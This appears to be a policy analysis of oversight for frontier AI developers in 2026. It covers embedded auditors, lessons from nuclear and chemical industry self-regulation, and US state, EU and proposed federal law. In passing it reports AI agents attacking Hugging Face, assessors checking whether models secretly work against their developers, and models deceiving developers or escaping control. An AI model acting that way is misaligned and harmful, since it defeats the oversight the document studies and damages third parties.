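One proposal is to create a body that inspects AI auditors, modeled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but the government would approve its standards. Several governments could appoint members of its board, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The American board's experience suggests that inspections can find bad audits without removing the reasons for them, so the new body would work best alongside a change in who chooses and pays the auditors. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic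 are planning would be a poor substitute if those companies controlled it, because they would then influence who could audit them.

### Objections to auditing

Some researchers doubt that the tests are good enough to support an audit. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford, one of Brundage's co-authors, adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex, particularly when several agents interact.

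However, much of an audit doesn't depend on predicting what a model will do. Auditors can check records, inspect systems and interview people to find out whether a company ran its tests on time, who approved a release and how the company protects its models from theft. The objection is much stronger for a claim that a model would never sabotage its developer's work. An auditor may have to report that nobody has enough evidence for such a claim, which would still be useful to know.

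Audits also add to the risk of leaks. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and an auditor who works for several rivals could carry information between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises, giving them monitored computers, and showing different secrets to different auditors. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a system in which neither side has to reveal its confidential material to the other, but only with small models. No precaution will eliminate leaks, but companies already accept a similar risk when they open their records to financial auditors and possible buyers.

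The shortage of auditors is harder to solve quickly. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide tested frontier AI full-time for outside organizations. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. They expect accounting firms, security companies and AI specialists to share the work, and want to train academics who already have many of the technical skills. Product testing shows that demand can eventually create a large industry. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organization, appears on 22 billion products a year.

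But that industry took decades to develop, whereas CNA reports that the companies in the accord agreed on December 3 to hire auditors by the end of the month. Too much demand too soon could reward firms that produce quick, shallow reports. Good auditors might also avoid the riskiest companies, because one lawsuit over a critical report could ruin a small firm. The legal safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues propose for independent researchers could protect auditors too.

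Findings can go out of date within days if a company changes a model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors review slow-changing things, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes. Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when any of them no longer held. There is no agreement on how big a change has to be to matter, but auditors could already state the exact model version and settings they examined, with almost no extra effort.

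Audits will probably still risk giving false reassurance even if the methods improve. Financial auditors promise only reasonable confidence that the accounts are sound, but many people think a clean audit means there was no fraud. People could likewise take an AAL-1 report, which covers a few weeks of work on one model, as proof that the whole company is safe. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level, its scope and any access the company refused. This would help regulators and insurers, who read such reports closely, more than it would help the public.

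A shallow audit could do harm if it replaced other protections. Brundage and colleagues warn that everyone else would be worse off if companies could escape most lawsuits by submitting to weak audits from unqualified firms. They also concede that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. Calling it a limited review would be more accurate and less likely to mislead.

### The first appointments

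Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for outsiders with employee-like access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will test models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. It adds that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report findings. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can do similar work for other developers.

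Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. That is about $200 million a year each, many times the estimated cost of auditing one company at the highest level. Money therefore seems unlikely to limit the depth of Anthropic's audits.

Accenture's independence is a bigger concern. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with frontier companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business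 group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron. Accenture could help outsiders judge how serious the conflict is by publishing what it earns from the partnership.

METR's staff inside Anthropic have a better claim to financial independence because, as of September, METR planned to pay for this work itself. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

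OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors on November 16. The details below come mainly from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
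| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms are the best known. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's announcement that it will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers, which is a useful protection because the refusal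 would itself draw attention.

The limits on access are more worrying. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it isn't technically feasible. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo hears from an employee OpenAI hasn't approved, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI would probably hesitate to talk on those terms, especially after the October dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

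OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Some limits are reasonable in a first trial, but this access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

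Apollo's four months and its access to training data and unreleased models resemble the AAL-2 assurance level, but Apollo's scope is much narrower. All four of OpenAI's assessors mainly study unintended behavior, so none appears to be checking the company's defenses against theft or its treatment of vulnerable users. METR's work inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, and its continuing presence is a feature of AAL-3.

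OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the accord. Since the accord sets no minimum level of access, a signatory could meet the December 31 deadline by hiring a firm for a few weeks of work at AAL-1.

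## Do voluntary norms work without legal backing?

The American nuclear and chemical industries each began to regulate themselves after a disaster, with different results. Nuclear operators set up a body that inspects their plants and works alongside a federal regulator. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct that required no outside checks for more than a decade. Their experience suggests that AI companies are more likely to keep promises like those in the White House accord if outsiders check on them.

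### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the utilities' plants. INPO has about 375 staff, some on loan from power companies, and an annual budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues.

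For a full review, 18 to 25 experts visit a plant. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and examine areas such as maintenance, training, fire protection and leadership. A smaller team visits midway between full reviews. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5, and the inspectors report to the company's chief executive in person. INPO then decides how closely to watch the plant. Strong plants get only routine contact, while weak ones need a recovery plan and help from INPO and other companies.

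Plants must also report their own mishaps, the most urgent within six business days. INPO looks for patterns and sends out four grades of report. Members must act on the recommendations in the top two grades, and inspectors later check whether they did. In 2016, INPO noticed that basic errors by reactor operators were becoming more common. It made more than 20 visits over the next two years to find out why, and it says that performance has since improved.

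INPO keeps its scores confidential, so the pressure to improve comes mostly from inside the industry. In 2007, according to the NRC, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies. An executive whose plant scores badly therefore has to answer to other executives. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, said that numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates help hold members to account.

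If a company ignores the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. The last resort is to suspend the company's membership. These steps are more serious because the industry's shared insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are also involved. INPO sends its evaluations to the insurer, which looks for problems that could affect a plant's coverage. INPO must also make sure that the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that the company hasn't reported itself. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

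The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, says that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and safety systems more reliable. That account doesn't establish how much INPO contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated the same plants throughout. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

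Even people who wanted to copy INPO have treated such a body as an addition to regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### Chemicals: a code without inspectors

The chemical industry started a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association made the program a condition of membership. Companies had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board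 members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the program, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

Most chemical companies stayed outside the program, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires from factories, and covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and about 160 in 1996.

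They first weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each one is. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, separately for each line of business and each year:

expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant was dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than this amount, and cleaner if it emitted less. King and Lenox tracked how the gap changed from year to year, allowing for size, starting level of pollution and other differences. In the table, a negative number means that members improved more slowly than non-members.

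| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Effect of membership on yearly improvement | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | −0.045 | Yes |
| Companies, allowing for lasting differences between them | −0.070 | No |
| Plants | −0.021 | Yes |
| Plants, allowing for lasting differences between them | −0.009 | No |

The effects are small, with the first about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. The two results that allow for lasting differences are imprecise because they depend on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. But none of the four results suggests that membership helped.

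King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. The yearly rate at which companies cut toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were still getting cleaner, but more slowly than non-members.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and they may have found it harder to improve for reasons unrelated to the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods uses pressure on a company's other plants. Suppose local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana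 is more likely to end up in the program, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more than similar plants outside the program, membership is a likely cause.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset three to four years of ordinary progress. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they acknowledge that their method assumes cleaning up one plant doesn't affect pollution at another. If Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, for example, membership would look worse than it was. The draft used a smaller sample and found smaller increases, and only in some of its calculations. The evidence that the program failed to reduce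 pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

The same researchers found that the program did reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A different method, which matches each member's plant with a similar non-member's, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 15% of the same starting rate.

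A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If AI norms work the same way, they will do more to prevent failures that embarrass a developer than to reduce risks that fall mainly on other people.

### Does an outside check fix the problem?

From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to get third-party certification, the outside check that its critics wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members and non-members among 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period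 and found no significant effect on accidents either.

These results are a warning for the White House accord, whose most concrete promise is that each company will hire an auditor. Responsible Care's codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution, so a certifier could confirm that a company had every procedure while its emissions stayed the same. Similarly, an AI auditor who only checks that a developer has internal controls could approve them without making the models any safer.

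King, then at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, considered outside checks useful. In the school's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that they judge compliance clearly and impartially. Third-party checks are one way to judge compliance, but they can't discipline members.

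### How AI compares

| Condition | Nuclear power | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Expert teams visit and score every plant | Companies graded themselves | A few assessors, on terms agreed with each developer |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, suspension, insurance problems | Expulsion, which the association never used | None in the accord |
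| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Partial |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC can shut a plant | Regulators enforced pollution law but not the code | Some state and European powers, and occasional federal action |

Inspection is the condition that AI developers are closest to meeting. METR's staff at Anthropic already see more than a certifier who only checks paperwork would. But INPO inspects the whole US nuclear power industry against common standards, which are often stricter than federal rules. AI developers have no common standard, and each negotiates its own inspection.

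It would also be hard to tell whether inspections were working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the government made factories publish their emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no similar record of near misses or dangerous behavior. A law requiring developers to report these would be useful even to people who prefer self-regulation, because the reports would provide evidence of whether self-regulation works.

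Sanctions are much weaker in AI than in nuclear power. If the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning expelled a member, the company could go on training models. Suspension from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) matters more because an insurer and a regulator take notice of it. Insurers could eventually play a similar part in AI, but some are excluding AI from their policies instead.

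AI companies share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed rules for every frontier developer. But a developer can also gain from a rival's accident if customers see it as the safer choice. Nuclear utilities had less to gain from each other's accidents because for a long time most of them didn't compete with one another. INPO reports that its members have kept sharing lessons where they now compete, which is encouraging, but power companies, unlike AI developers, don't win customers by being first to build the most advanced technology.

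A shared reputation can also weaken the pressure to improve. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and that this harm decreased once Responsible Care began. The program seems to have protected companies from one another's mistakes while failing to cut their pollution. King and Lenox describe such programs as a possible "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless members look alike. The accord could have this effect if the public treats every signatory as equally safe.

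The remaining condition, a regulator in reserve, depends on the law.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws specifically on the safety of frontier models: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes them as close to a national framework, because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. The European Union's AI Act applies to models on the European market. Developers can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the act.

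| | California: Transparency in Frontier AI Act | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Much the same | Strictest duties for models trained with over 10²⁵ operations |
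| Disclosure | Public safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Mostly to regulators, with some public summaries |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay, which the code sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for certain safety staff, plus an anonymous internal channel | Some protection | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the act |
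| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | No audit of the company, but the code calls for outside tests of most models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois law requires an audit, which the California and New York laws do not. Large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety policies. A company that promises little will therefore find the audit easier to pass.

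The state penalties are small. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while Anthropic expects to spend about $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture. A company that wanted to break the law could easily afford the fine. The law probably has more effect by putting a company's promises on the public record, where a false statement could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. The European penalty is more serious, since 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

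California's law covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe can also count. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. INPO, by contrast, collects reports of much smaller mishaps so that other nuclear plants can learn from them.

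The record of enforcement is too short to show whether any of these laws changes what companies do. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties for less than a year, the European Commission has been able to impose fines for about four months, and New York's act hasn't taken effect. The evidence that law influences company policies is better. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a new governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq.

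### Could federal law override the states?

Congress has not overridden the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that politicians from both parties objected and that many critics questioned the order's legal basis. Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis argued that "an executive order can't block states". The order can lead to lawsuits and put pressure on state budgets, but it doesn't repeal any state law.

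An act of Congress could override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that this provision drew the most opposition. By early December, none of the three main federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, according to the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

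### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government can already act against a particular model. In June 2026, it imposed export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions suspended Fable 5 within days of its launch, and the government lifted them around the end of the month. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as a standoff that affected AI politics around the world.

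The episode shows that the government can move much faster than Congress. It also weakens the claim that frontier developers face no regulator. But an order against one company's models doesn't set out what other developers must do to avoid the same treatment. The NRC's threat is more effective because its license conditions apply to every plant, so operators know in advance what could get them shut down.

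How the government uses case-by-case power also depends on who holds office. Officials could suspend a safe model for political reasons or leave a dangerous one alone because its maker had friends in government. Even companies that oppose regulation have some reason to prefer a law that defines when the government may act and lets them challenge its decisions in court.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would strictly limit the government's power to block AI models. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval would be a good protection against arbitrary orders.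 The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the government would need a new law to block a model over any other kind of danger.

### Three proposals in Congress

Each of the three main proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is the closest to the nuclear arrangement because it would add inspection, sanctions and a regulator in reserve. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the new regulator would license independent organizations to assess developers' practices. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek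 civil or criminal penalties if the company disobeyed. Developers would also have to write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. The revised version's main weakness is that it sets no binding federal safety standards, so assessors could demand different things.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government would have to show that it was dangerous. The approval requirement would be a much stronger check on releases, but it wouldn't by itself stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

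The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model does unintended harm to third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used the liability rule against OpenAI. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which none of the companies' joint promises allows. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the recent pace of improvement, several generations of models would come out before then.

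None of these proposals is close to becoming law. After the midterm elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favor, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting and requirements for a way to shut models down might win that much support.

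### Is it too early for a law?

Opponents argue that a law written now would preserve bad standards. One example is the use of training operations to decide which models a law covers. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models now exceed the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule meant for the few most powerful models could soon cover many ordinary ones, and it could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

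This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but it is weaker against laws that require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and admit auditors, because those duties don't depend on how models work. Lawmakers can also leave the details to a regulator that can update them, or set a minimum and let an industry body demand more, as INPO does. States have also moved quickly. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws within ten months, and the third law added the audits that the first two lacked.

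A more serious danger is that the law will accept companies' own standards as good enough. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the companies decide what the frameworks say. If courts and customers treat a published framework as proof of reasonable care, companies will have less reason to improve it. Delaying the law wouldn't reduce this danger, but a regulator with the power to reject weak frameworks would.

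The other objection is that strict rules would push AI development elsewhere. Trump said that strongly implemented regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and his administration defends its campaign against state laws as necessary to compete with China. The present state laws are a poor example of this danger, because they depend on where a developer's users are, and a developer can't escape them by moving its offices. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill, which Transformer takes as a sign that they don't expect it to burden them much. Their support is weaker evidence about smaller companies, but the bill applies only to the largest developers.

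The objection is more persuasive against rules that delay releases. If American companies had to wait months for approval while Chinese companies released similar models, some customers would switch, and the public would be exposed to the Chinese models anyway. Lawmakers could limit the loss by requiring approval only for the most capable models and setting a deadline for the regulator's decision. A domestic law can't eliminate it, because American regulators can't make Chinese developers wait.

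Delay also hurts the industry. Transformer argues that the campaign to prevent federal AI laws has backfired, because states filled the gap and safety advocates will no longer accept a federal law weaker than the one in Illinois. The nuclear and chemical industries both waited for a disaster before they organized, and even then the chemical industry spent years without effective checks. Waiting for a disaster is much harder to defend with AI, because the first one might be too large to recover from.
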